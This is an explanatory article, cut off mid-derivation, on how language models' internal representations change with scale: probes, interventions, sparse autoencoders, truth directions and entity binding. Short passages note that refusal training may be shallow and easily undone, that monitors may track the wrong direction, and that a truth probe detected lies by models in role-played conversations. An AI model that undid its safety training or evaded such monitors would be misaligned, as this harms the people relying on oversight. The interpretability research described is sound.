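# How the internal representations of language models change in kind with size, and what that means for fine-tuning research

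## What does it mean for a model's internals to change in kind as it grows?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every piece of text that could come next in a passage. A chatbot writes its answers by repeating this step. Training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Researchers usually measure a model's size, or scale, by how many parameters it has. Models open to outside study range from tens of millions of parameters to many billions. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are usually closed and far larger than the models whose internals researchers have examined in detail.

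A language model learns its procedures for making predictions during training, without anyone designing them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those procedures are. Most of their detailed findings come from small models, including those about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Whether these findings hold for a frontier model depends largely on whether bigger models use more of the same procedures or different ones.

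### One sentence through a transformer

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, that vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back, so that after L layers the vector for a token is a plain sum:

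$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$

x₀ is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the contributions from the two halves of each layer. The first half consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and copies a transformed mixture of their contents into the current one. The second half is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token, "is", into probabilities for the next token, and "Paris" should be the most likely.

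*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traces how GPT-2 and other models process factual prompts like this. The layers first enrich the vector at the subject, "France", until it encodes many things related to France. Information about the relation, "capital of", moves to the last token. Attention from the last token to the subject then extracts the requested attribute, and blocking that attention sharply reduces extraction. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) breaks this process down further, by attention head. Some heads attend to the subject and retrieve facts about it whether or not they are relevant to the prompt, so they might promote the French language as readily as Paris. Others attend to the relation and promote capitals in general, without favouring the right one. The model answers "Paris" because the heads' combined contribution is largest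 for that answer.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A feature is a property of the input, or of the coming output, that the model represents internally, such as "this is about France" or "the next word is a capital". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of the term. The field's working hypothesis is that models store concepts as linear representations, which are directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes during a run). Moving the activations along one of these directions makes the concept more or less present. There is good evidence that some concepts are stored this way, but the stronger claim that all of them are is false for at least some models.

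The easiest way to look for such a direction is with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. If a probe can predict from the vector at "France" that the country is in Europe, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and that spurious correlations are more likely in high-dimensional activations. The second problem is worse when comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model has a wider residual stream, which gives the classifier more numbers in which to find a pattern by chance.

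Learning what a model uses requires a causal intervention, which involves changing or removing an internal activation during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the experimenter runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place in the run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries what distinguishes the two prompts. The method cannot detect what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

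Researchers can combine many interventions to identify a circuit, the small set of attention heads, MLP layers and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. They judge a circuit by whether it reproduces the full model's performance when everything else is switched off, whether it contains unnecessary parts, and whether it leaves out parts that matter. A circuit can score well on average and still fit individual prompts poorly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as moving from asking whether a model encodes a property, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to what algorithm connects input to output. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), cautions that a linear probe, which addresses the first question, may be a useful clue but is not by itself a mechanistic explanation.

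All of this requires knowing which features to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find features without specifying them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct a model's activations using a few features from a large set. The set is large because models seem to pack more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In simplified form, the encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f of mostly zeros, and the decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions, one for each non-zero entry.

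Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the tool in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to trace computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" activated an internal "Texas" step, which combined with a "say a capital" feature to produce "Austin". Interventions supported the interpretations. When the researchers replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little".

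Sparse autoencoders lose a good deal of the information in a model's activations, though. Sharkey and colleagues report that when GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features found also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have one. So if two autoencoders find different features in a small and a large model, the difference may lie in the autoencoders rather than in the models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has published more of these tools than almost anyone, says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on them.

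### More of the same, or something else

A model's internals change in kind when a description that is correct for the small model would be wrong for the large one, even with every number in the description updated. If the larger model does the same job by the same mechanism, only more strongly, earlier in training, or with the work spread over more attention heads, the change is one of degree.

Previous-token heads, which are attention heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one, are a clear example of a change in degree rather than kind. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) followed them through the training of four models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine separately initialised runs of each. The heads formed at around 1,000 training steps, or some two billion tokens of text, in all four models.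 A single curve that ignored model size explained 95% of the variation in their strength. In the larger models, their strength began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what the models do with the result, but nothing in the finding suggests that the larger models use a new mechanism.

Trott distinguishes five respects in which two models' mechanisms can match: what they do, where they sit, when in training they form, how they connect to other components, and what region of the model's weights or activations they occupy. Only a match in function is strictly necessary for them to count as the same mechanism. The previous-token heads matched well in when they formed but rather poorly in where they sat, even between runs of the same size.

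Four forms of change go beyond degree:

- A mechanism appears. The larger model contains a circuit that the smaller one lacks, and removing it costs the larger model an ability. The difficulty is that a failed search does not prove absence, since a faint version of the circuit may have escaped it.
- A representation becomes cleaner and more general. A small model might keep one direction for true statements about cities and another for true statements about arithmetic, where a large model has a single direction that serves for both. One can test this by training a probe on one topic, trying it on the other, and then intervening along the direction.
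- One mechanism takes over from another. Both models answer correctly but by different routes. A small model might complete "The capital of France is" from a loose association between the words, and a larger one by looking the fact up. Disabling the old route would then ruin the small model's answer and barely touch the large one's.
- The work moves to other layers. Layer numbers mislead here, because larger models usually have more layers. A job done at layer 3 of 6 and at layer 18 of 36 has not moved in the relevant sense, while a shift from the middle of the stack to its last quarter has.

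The last of these is the weakest example of a change in kind, since an algorithm can move to a different layer without otherwise changing. It still matters in practice, because anyone who transfers an intervention from one model to another must choose which layer to apply it to.

### Comparing sizes within one family

Models from different developers differ in many ways besides size, so comparing a small one with a large one reveals little about the effect of size. Researchers therefore compare models within a family, which is a set of models of different sizes that share a developer and a general design. Four families recur in this literature: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, LLaMA from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, and Gemma from Google.

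*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) offers the most tightly controlled comparison of model sizes. It trained eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and released 154 snapshots of each model saved during training. Differences between these models therefore cannot come from differences in their training text. But the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters, is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the number of tokens per parameter also varies, from over 4,000 for the smallest model to about 25 for the largest.

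The dimensions of a model also don't all grow together. The 70-million-parameter model has 6 layers of 8 heads and a residual stream 512 numbers wide, while the 12-billion-parameter model has 36 layers of 40 heads and a width of 5,120. But the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter one (16 against 24) and a third as many heads in total (128 against 384). If a study compared only those two and found a mechanism on fewer heads in the larger model, the difference would reflect the models' shape rather than their size.

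Behaviour alone does not show what changed inside a model. Biderman and colleagues found that partway through training, in Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters and up, accuracy began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern. This sharp difference between sizes could reflect a new mechanism, a change of mechanism, or an old mechanism that had grown strong enough to affect the score.

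Pythia models of different sizes were trained on identical data, but this cannot be assumed for LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. Those families have more recent designs and, in some cases, larger models. Gemma has the best tools for studying internals. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models at 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters.

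### The assumption about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model. It includes instruction tuning on examples of good answers, preference training on people's choices between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. One account, mechanism reuse, is that fine-tuning changes behaviour by strengthening, weakening or redirecting a mechanism the pretrained model already had. For example, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) found largely the same circuit for tracking objects in LLaMA-7B before and after fine-tuning, although the circuit gained attention heads in two of the three tuned versions.

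The assumption at issue is that fine-tuning acts on the same structures in a frontier model as in a small one. This requires two things to be true. The frontier model must contain those structures, doing the same job, before fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning must then act on them rather than on something else. Either condition can fail without the other. For example, a frontier model might have the same direction that governs refusal in a small model, but still learn to refuse through a richer mechanism that the small model never had.

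People make the assumption mostly because they have little choice. Probes and interventions need access to a model's activations, which developers of closed models do not normally give to outsiders. Larger models also cost much more to study. Trott ran his whole study on a laptop, whereas Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total, for models of up to 27 billion parameters. Some researchers also hope that small models will help explain larger ones. Elhage and colleagues started with transformers of two layers or fewer to find simple patterns, at least some of which they expected to carry over to larger models. Google DeepMind (2024), however, named hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as problems that arise only with larger models. That is too strong for hallucinations,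 since small models often invent facts, but it shows that the people who build interpretability tools do not expect small models to contain everything of interest.

The answer matters for safety training. In an early 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that existing fine-tuning methods seem to make mainly shallow edits to what the pretrained model already contains, so training a model to refuse harmful requests may be easy to undo. If that holds for frontier models, a dangerous ability can remain intact in a model that refuses to use it, and a little further training could bring it back. If fine-tuning makes deeper changes in larger models, the warning is too pessimistic, but a monitor built to track the direction that mattered in a small model could be tracking the wrong thing.

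## Do larger models represent truth more cleanly?

The best-known evidence that a representation becomes cleaner and more general with scale concerns truth. A model's activations differ in many ways between "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Australia." One of those differences might be a truth direction, a linear representation that separates true statements from false ones on any topic. By 2023 several groups had trained probes that could tell true statements from false ones, but the probes were brittle. Levinstein and Herrmann found that one of them failed on sentences containing "not", which suggests that it had learned something that only correlated with truth in its training data.

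In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) searched LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters for a direction that persists across such changes. They concluded that linear representations of truth emerge with scale, but only part of their evidence supports this well.

### Finding where to look

Marks and Tegmark wrote statements so simple that the models very likely had the relevant knowledge. Otherwise, a difference between sizes might only reflect what the smaller model had never learned. Each dataset has one topic and one template. One contains statements about which country a city of over 500,000 people is in, another contains translations of 354 Spanish words, and two more contain comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Other datasets add "not" to the statements about cities and Spanish words, or join two city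 statements with "and" or "or". In the false city statements, Marks and Tegmark used each country as often as it appeared in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also used three messier datasets from earlier work as harder tests.

To find which activations mattered, they used the same kind of swap as in the France and Italy example. The prompt gave two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They took residual stream vectors from a second run, which had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" to make the statement true, and inserted them into the first run one token and layer at a time. They recorded how far each vector moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

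In the 13B model, the vectors that mattered fell into three groups. The first was over the city's name and probably encoded the city. The second was at the end of the prompt and encoded the answer the model was about to give. The third was over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Its position suggested that it summarised the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark took it to hold the statement's truth value and made their later measurements there.

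The 70B model was less consistent, showing this summarising behaviour for statements about cities but not about Spanish words. This inconsistency complicates the causal results below.

### Three sizes, three pictures

Marks and Tegmark examined how the models arrange true and false statements using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method uses no labels, so true and false statements separate in the resulting plot only if the difference between them is among the largest in the data. In the 13B and 70B models, they separated clearly on each of the simple datasets.

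The three sizes differed most on the number comparisons:

- In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
- In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but along opposite directions. Moving from false to true among the "larger than" statements meant moving from true to false among the "smaller than" ones.
- In the 70B model, both sets separated along a common direction.

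Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface characteristics of the text and that larger ones represent increasingly abstract concepts. A mid-sized model might represent something like how closely two things are associated, which would agree with truth on plain statements but conflict with it on negated ones. For example, this feature would be equally high for "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

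That account also limits what we can conclude from the plots, because a plot of the largest differences shows whichever feature varies more. The 13B model could contain a common truth direction hidden by a stronger feature. If so, the 13B and 70B models would have the same two features and differ only in the features' relative strength, which would be a change of degree. The step from 7B to 13B looks more like a change in kind, but the 7B model could still have a truth direction too faint to appear in the plot.

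The same sequence occurs within a single model. In the early layers of the 13B model, true and false city statements separate along one direction, and their negations separate along the opposite direction. By layer 12 the two directions are roughly at right angles, and in later layers they line up. A plot taken from one layer of each model could therefore show the models at different stages of the same process.

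### Probes built from two averages

Researchers usually train linear probes with logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates the two classes. Marks and Tegmark point out that the resulting direction can differ from the one the model uses. Suppose the model stores truth along one direction and an irrelevant feature along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. Logistic regression will tilt its boundary to cancel the irrelevant feature, which improves classification but moves the probe's direction away from the truth direction.

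Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, simply takes the difference between two averages:

$\theta_{mm} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation over true statements and μ⁻ the mean over false ones. To classify a new activation x, the probe computes

$p(x) = \sigma(\theta_{mm}^{T} x)$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, a corrected version, $\sigma(\theta_{mm}^{T} \Sigma^{-1} x)$, uses the covariance matrix Σ to allow for interfering features. The correction adjusts the boundary and leaves the candidate direction θ as it was.

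Probes of every type generalised better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, whichever method Marks and Tegmark used. In the 7B model, mass-mean probes did worse than the others. This transfer between tasks is better evidence than the plots, because the two tasks share almost no vocabulary or sentence structure, but it doesn't show that the models use the direction.

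### What happens when the direction is moved

To test that, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it shifted the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. All the test statements were claims about what Spanish words mean, and the prompt asked the model to label them "TRUE" or "FALSE".

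They report the result as a normalised indirect effect (NIE). For false statements it is

$NIE = \frac{PD^{-}_{*} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}}$

PD is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. PD⁻ is its value on false statements, PD⁺ is its value on true ones, and the star marks the value after the intervention. An NIE of 0 means the intervention had no effect. An NIE of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones.

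| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 70B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .55 | .19 | .99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .58 | .90 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .61 | .52 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | .85 | .81 | .97 | .95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | .28 | .61 | .27 | .96 |
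| Larger than | Mass-mean | .71 | .67 | .79 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | .07 | .54 | .13 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | .26 | .66 | .53 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .18 | .08 | .46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | .70 | .68 | .54 | .27 |

For example, if a model had a PD of −0.6 on false statements and +0.6 on true ones, the gap would be 1.2. An NIE of .13 would move false statements to about −0.44, so the model would still label most of them "FALSE". An NIE of .77 would move them to about +0.32, so it would label most of them "TRUE".

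For probes trained on cities, the false-to-true effect rises from .13 in the 13B model to .55 in the 70B model with logistic regression, but falls from .77 to .58 with mass-mean. The truth direction therefore seems to gain or lose influence with scale depending on the probing method. The pattern extends beyond cities. Every logistic-regression probe trained on true and false statements had a larger effect in the 70B model, while the false-to-true effect of the mass-mean probes fell in three cases out of four.

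The best direction found in the 13B model affected answers about as much as the best one in the 70B model (.85 against .81 from false to true), but the method used to find the direction mattered much less in the larger model. Across all the truth probes, including an unsupervised type not shown in the table, false-to-true effects ranged from .07 to .85 in the 13B model and only from .54 to .81 in the 70B model. In the 13B model, logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about as well as mass-mean probes did but hardly influenced the answers. One explanation is that fewer features interfere with truth in the 70B model, so different methods arrive at nearly the same direction. That would be a cleaner representation, but it does not mean that the larger model relies more on truth.

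Marks and Tegmark edited the activations at the end of the statement, which may also have lowered the 70B figures. For Spanish translations, the 70B model did not show the summarising behaviour there. But true-to-false interventions in the same place had nearly their full effect, so the location is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The causal experiments left out the 7B model, so the claim that a truth direction emerges between 7B and 13B is based only on plots and probe accuracy. The only causal comparison is between two models that both have such a direction. These results support the claim that truth is easier to find in larger models, but they don't show that the smallest model lacks a truth direction or that the largest depends on one more than smaller models do.

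### Truth, or merely likely text

True sentences are often also more probable, so a probe could learn to recognise likely text rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark checked for this in two ways, first by using negated statements. A model given "The city of Paris is not in" rates "France" as the most probable country, although that would make the sentence false. Truth and the probability that the 70B model assigned to the text correlated at −.63 for the negated city statements and −.89 for the negated Spanish translations. A probe that tracked probability would get most of these statements wrong.

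For the second check, they built a dataset of 10,000 nonfactual passages, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to distinguish the two kinds of passage did well on some of the true/false datasets and worse than chance on others. So, judging by classification, the models represent something beyond the plausibility of the text.

The causal evidence is weaker on this point. Marks and Tegmark measured every effect on plain Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of .95. In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction for likely text had a false-to-true effect of .70, close to the .77 for the direction trained on cities. In the 70B model, its effect was larger than that of the cities direction (.68 against .58). Its effect from true to false was much smaller (.27 against .89), which suggests that the two directions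 differ. But Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it worked so well from false to true. Repeating the interventions on negated translations, where truth and probability diverge, would have been a stricter test.

"The Geometry of Truth" acknowledges two other limits. It studies only LLaMA-2, and its statements are so uncontroversial that truth cannot be separated from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". A direction that tracks what most people believe would have passed all of its tests.

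### Do newer models of the same size have what LLaMA-2-7B lacked?

If parameter count were the cause, later models of about 7 billion parameters should look like LLaMA-2-7B. They do not. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found the same arrangement in LLaMA-3-8B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-2-27B. They modelled the activation for a statement as

$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau t_G + \tau p t_P$

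Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The direction t_P reverses under negation, much as a direction tracking close association would. A probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture of t_G and t_P, which explains why it fails on sentences containing "not".

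The number comparisons allow a fairly direct check against the earlier work. In the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along t_G and not along t_P. A probe trained only on other topics classified them with 98% and 99% accuracy. So an 8B model from 2024 has the common direction that appeared only at 70B in the 2023 plots. The comparison isn't exact, because Bürger and colleagues found their directions using labelled statements, which can reveal a weak feature that principal component analysis misses. They also didn't test LLaMA-2-7B or intervene on any model.

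In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included LLaMA-2-7B among the models they studied. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested the probes on negated versions of those statements. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a lower score means that the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass.

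| Model | Topics on which probes generalised to negation, out of six |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Within each generation the larger model did better, so size is still associated with a more general truth direction. But the newer 8B model matched the older 13B one and far outdid the older 7B one, and the size difference between 7B and 8B is probably too small to explain that. A difference in training or design between the two generations is a likelier explanation. Instruction tuning did not make the truth direction general, since probes on the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B also failed on all six topics.

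Bao and colleagues describe the pattern as a correlation with a model's general capability, which covers both size and training. To check that the probes were not producing the result by themselves, they also tested them on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On one topic, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.58 on that model and reached 1.0 on the trained one.

The depth at which they probed probably affected the counts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on plain city statements classified those statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But the probes at layers 4 to 10 gave almost every negated statement the wrong label, and only those in the middle layers generalised well.

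At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share.

Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues had both studied their 8B models at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional arrangement may be an intermediate stage in forming a general truth direction. By the same reasoning, the result of four topics out of six may understate what Llama-3.1-8B represents a few layers later.

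LLaMA-2-7B could in principle follow the same process more slowly. Bao and colleagues chose layers by how well true and false statements separated in each one. In LLaMA-2-7B, that measure had a clear peak only for the Spanish translations, so it was a poor guide to which layer to probe. Probing every layer, as was done for Llama-3.1-8B, would show whether LLaMA-2-7B forms a general truth direction in a late layer or not at all.

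### How general the newer models' truth directions are

A truth direction that still works on negated statements may work for only a narrow range of truths. Poulis and colleagues compared factual recall with counting and arithmetic. True and false factual statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", became separable in early to middle layers. Statements that required counting over a list of five or six cities became separable much later, as did equations such as "37 + 15 = 52". The directions for these harder tasks were also less stable from one layer to the next. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction again, and could make probes generalise better on factual recall. The truth direction found in a model therefore depends on the task, the layer and the prompt.

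*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports a more negative result for probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. The paper tested them on Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using seven question sets that covered general knowledge, biology, arithmetic and other subjects. The probes transferred between sets that tested factual recall, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and the ones on mathematics or biology. Training a probe on all the other sets didn't fix this, and no weighted combination of the other sets' probes matched a probe trained on the target task.

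"Orthogonal" is slightly too strong. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's residual stream would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.3 would still be considerable overlap. The finding that probes failed to transfer doesn't depend on whether they are strictly orthogonal, though.

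The result also contradicts the work on statements less directly than it seems to. Judging someone else's sentence is a different problem from predicting one's own mistakes, and a model can make a mistake because it represents a false answer as true. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements carried over to answering questions in Llama-3.1-8B. When they kept only the answers their probe accepted, about 80% of them, accuracy on a trivia test rose from 55% to 64%. Bürger and colleagues also used a probe trained on simple statements to distinguish lies from honest replies in role-played conversations, with 94% accuracy. These results are useful, but they come from short answers and a small set of scenarios.

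The three models Azizian and colleagues studied have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the separate directions merge in larger models. The evidence from models of up to 70 billion parameters mainly covers simple facts and their negations.

### How a truth direction could form

A language model may represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that registers whether the text so far is true can predict the rest better. For example, if a page has claimed that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely to be false too. In a collection of news articles labelled for factuality, they found that two events from the same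 article were both definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict.

They built the simplest model in which this could happen, a transformer with a single attention layer. Each training example has four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. The first pair thus reveals whether to trust memory when predicting the last token. With many possible attributes, the benefit of knowing this is

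$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho) \log_2 (1-\rho)$

bits per example. It is largest, at one bit, when half the examples are true. When 99% are true it is only about 0.08 bits, so the incentive is weak but present.

The mechanism works by cancellation. In the most simplified version, every word has its own input coordinate e and output coordinate u, and a single matrix W determines what attention adds to the residual stream. After training, W does roughly the following to "France" and "Paris", where the α and β terms are positive numbers:

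$W e_{France} = -\alpha_1 e_{France} + \beta_1 u_{Paris}$

$W e_{Paris} = \alpha_2 e_{France} - \beta_2 u_{Paris}$

The first line contains the memorised fact, since "France" promotes "Paris", and it also subtracts "France". The second line does the reverse. When "France" and "Paris" occur together, attention adds both lines, and they largely cancel. If the text has "France, Rome" instead, "Rome" contributes terms for Italy and Rome that nothing cancels, so the resulting vector is longer than for the true pair. The difference in squared length is proportional to $\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \beta_1\beta_2$.

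Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length, then turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. The vector is short after a true pair and long after a false one. Rescaling therefore enlarges the prediction for the second subject after a true pair and shrinks it after a false one, which makes the model more confident in the fact it has memorised when the pair is true. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the first attribute, a linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones only if the model includes the normalisation step.

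They also trained a version in which every part of the model could learn, with 512 subjects, a residual stream 256 numbers wide and 99% true examples. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at that stage gave the memorised answer even after a false statement. The linear truth encoding appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model began to put less probability on the memorised answer after a false statement. The order makes sense, because a model can only identify a wrong answer once it has learned the right one.

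One layer is enough to form a linear truth encoding, which complicates the idea that such encodings emerge with size. When Ravfogel and colleagues varied the width and the number of facts, the encoding failed to persist only in the narrowest model, with 32 dimensions. In wider models, it depended on the model learning the facts and then training for long enough. Size could still help a real language model indirectly, by letting it learn more facts or learn them sooner. But longer or better training could do the same, which would fit the difference between LLaMA-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

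However, the toy model doesn't explain the differences that Marks and Tegmark found between sizes. It has only one relation between subjects and attributes, and no negation. A statement counts as true if it gives the attribute that usually follows its subject in training. The toy model shows how a model could learn to separate true from false statements of one kind, but not why the directions for different kinds of statement would line up in a larger model.

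Some of its predictions hold in real models. In LLaMA-3-8B, placing two false sentences before a statement instead of two true ones made the correct completion about 4.5 times less probable, and moving the activations towards "true" made it more probable again. The two phases are harder to see. Ravfogel and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through training, measuring the share of facts it completed correctly and the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true. The two measures were 24% and 0.59 at step 3,000, 66% and 0.75 at step 20,000, and 88% and 0.83 at the end of training. Memorisation rose faster at first, but the truth signal grew alongside it rather than appearing abruptly.

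They also did not find that layer normalisation produced the signal in Pythia. The signal built up gradually over many layers, so a larger model may reach a similar encoding by a different mechanism from the toy model's. They tested only one of the eight Pythia sizes. Running the same measurements on the others, which trained on the same text, would help show whether smaller models develop a weaker truth signal or the same one later.

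## Which mechanisms for using context appear or take over only in larger models?

A truth direction reflects facts that a model learned in training. Models also have to use information found only in the prompt, such as where each character in a story lives or what rule a list of examples follows. There is evidence that a mechanism for tracking who lives where appears in larger models. One kind of attention head also seems to take over from another in larger models when they learn from examples.

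### Keeping Alice with France

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, a model has to recall the capital of Thailand from training. It also has to connect Bob with Thailand, using information found only in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt call making this connection the binding problem.

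They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, or binding ID. It attaches label 0 to both "Alice" and "France", and label 1 to both "Bob" and "Thailand". When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching label. The labels are vectors, and the model attaches them by simple addition:

$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)$

$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$

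Here e is an entity (a name), a is an attribute (a country) and k is the number of the pair. Γ_E and Γ_A are the model's activations at the name and the country. Each activation is the sum of an f term, which depends only on the word, and a binding vector b, which depends only on k. France is in the first pair, so the activation at "France" is f_A(France) + b_A(0). If the prompt had put Thailand first, "Thailand" would have the same b_A(0).

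If this account is right, the activation at "France" contains nothing relevant to the question except the country and its label. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability and tested it in LLaMA-30B. They replaced the activation at "France" with the activation at the first country in a second prompt, which was about other people and countries. They held the activations at the other names and countries fixed so that the change could not spread to them. If the new country was Japan, the model should then place Alice in Tokyo and still place Bob in Bangkok. The results matched this prediction. When they also replaced the activation at "Alice" in the same way, the model paired the new name with the new country, and it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates when asked about Alice.

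A model could also match names to countries by their order in the text. LLaMA and Pythia models apply position information inside each attention layer and do not store it in the residual stream, so an experimenter can change where a token appears to be without changing its contents. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two names until they had swapped places. If the model matched by order, its answers should have reversed, but they barely changed. When they moved the countries instead, each country became slightly more probable the later it appeared, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treated this as a general bias towards recent text and corrected for it when they calculated accuracy.

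The most direct test changes the labels and leaves the words alone. The difference between the two countries' binding vectors is

$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$

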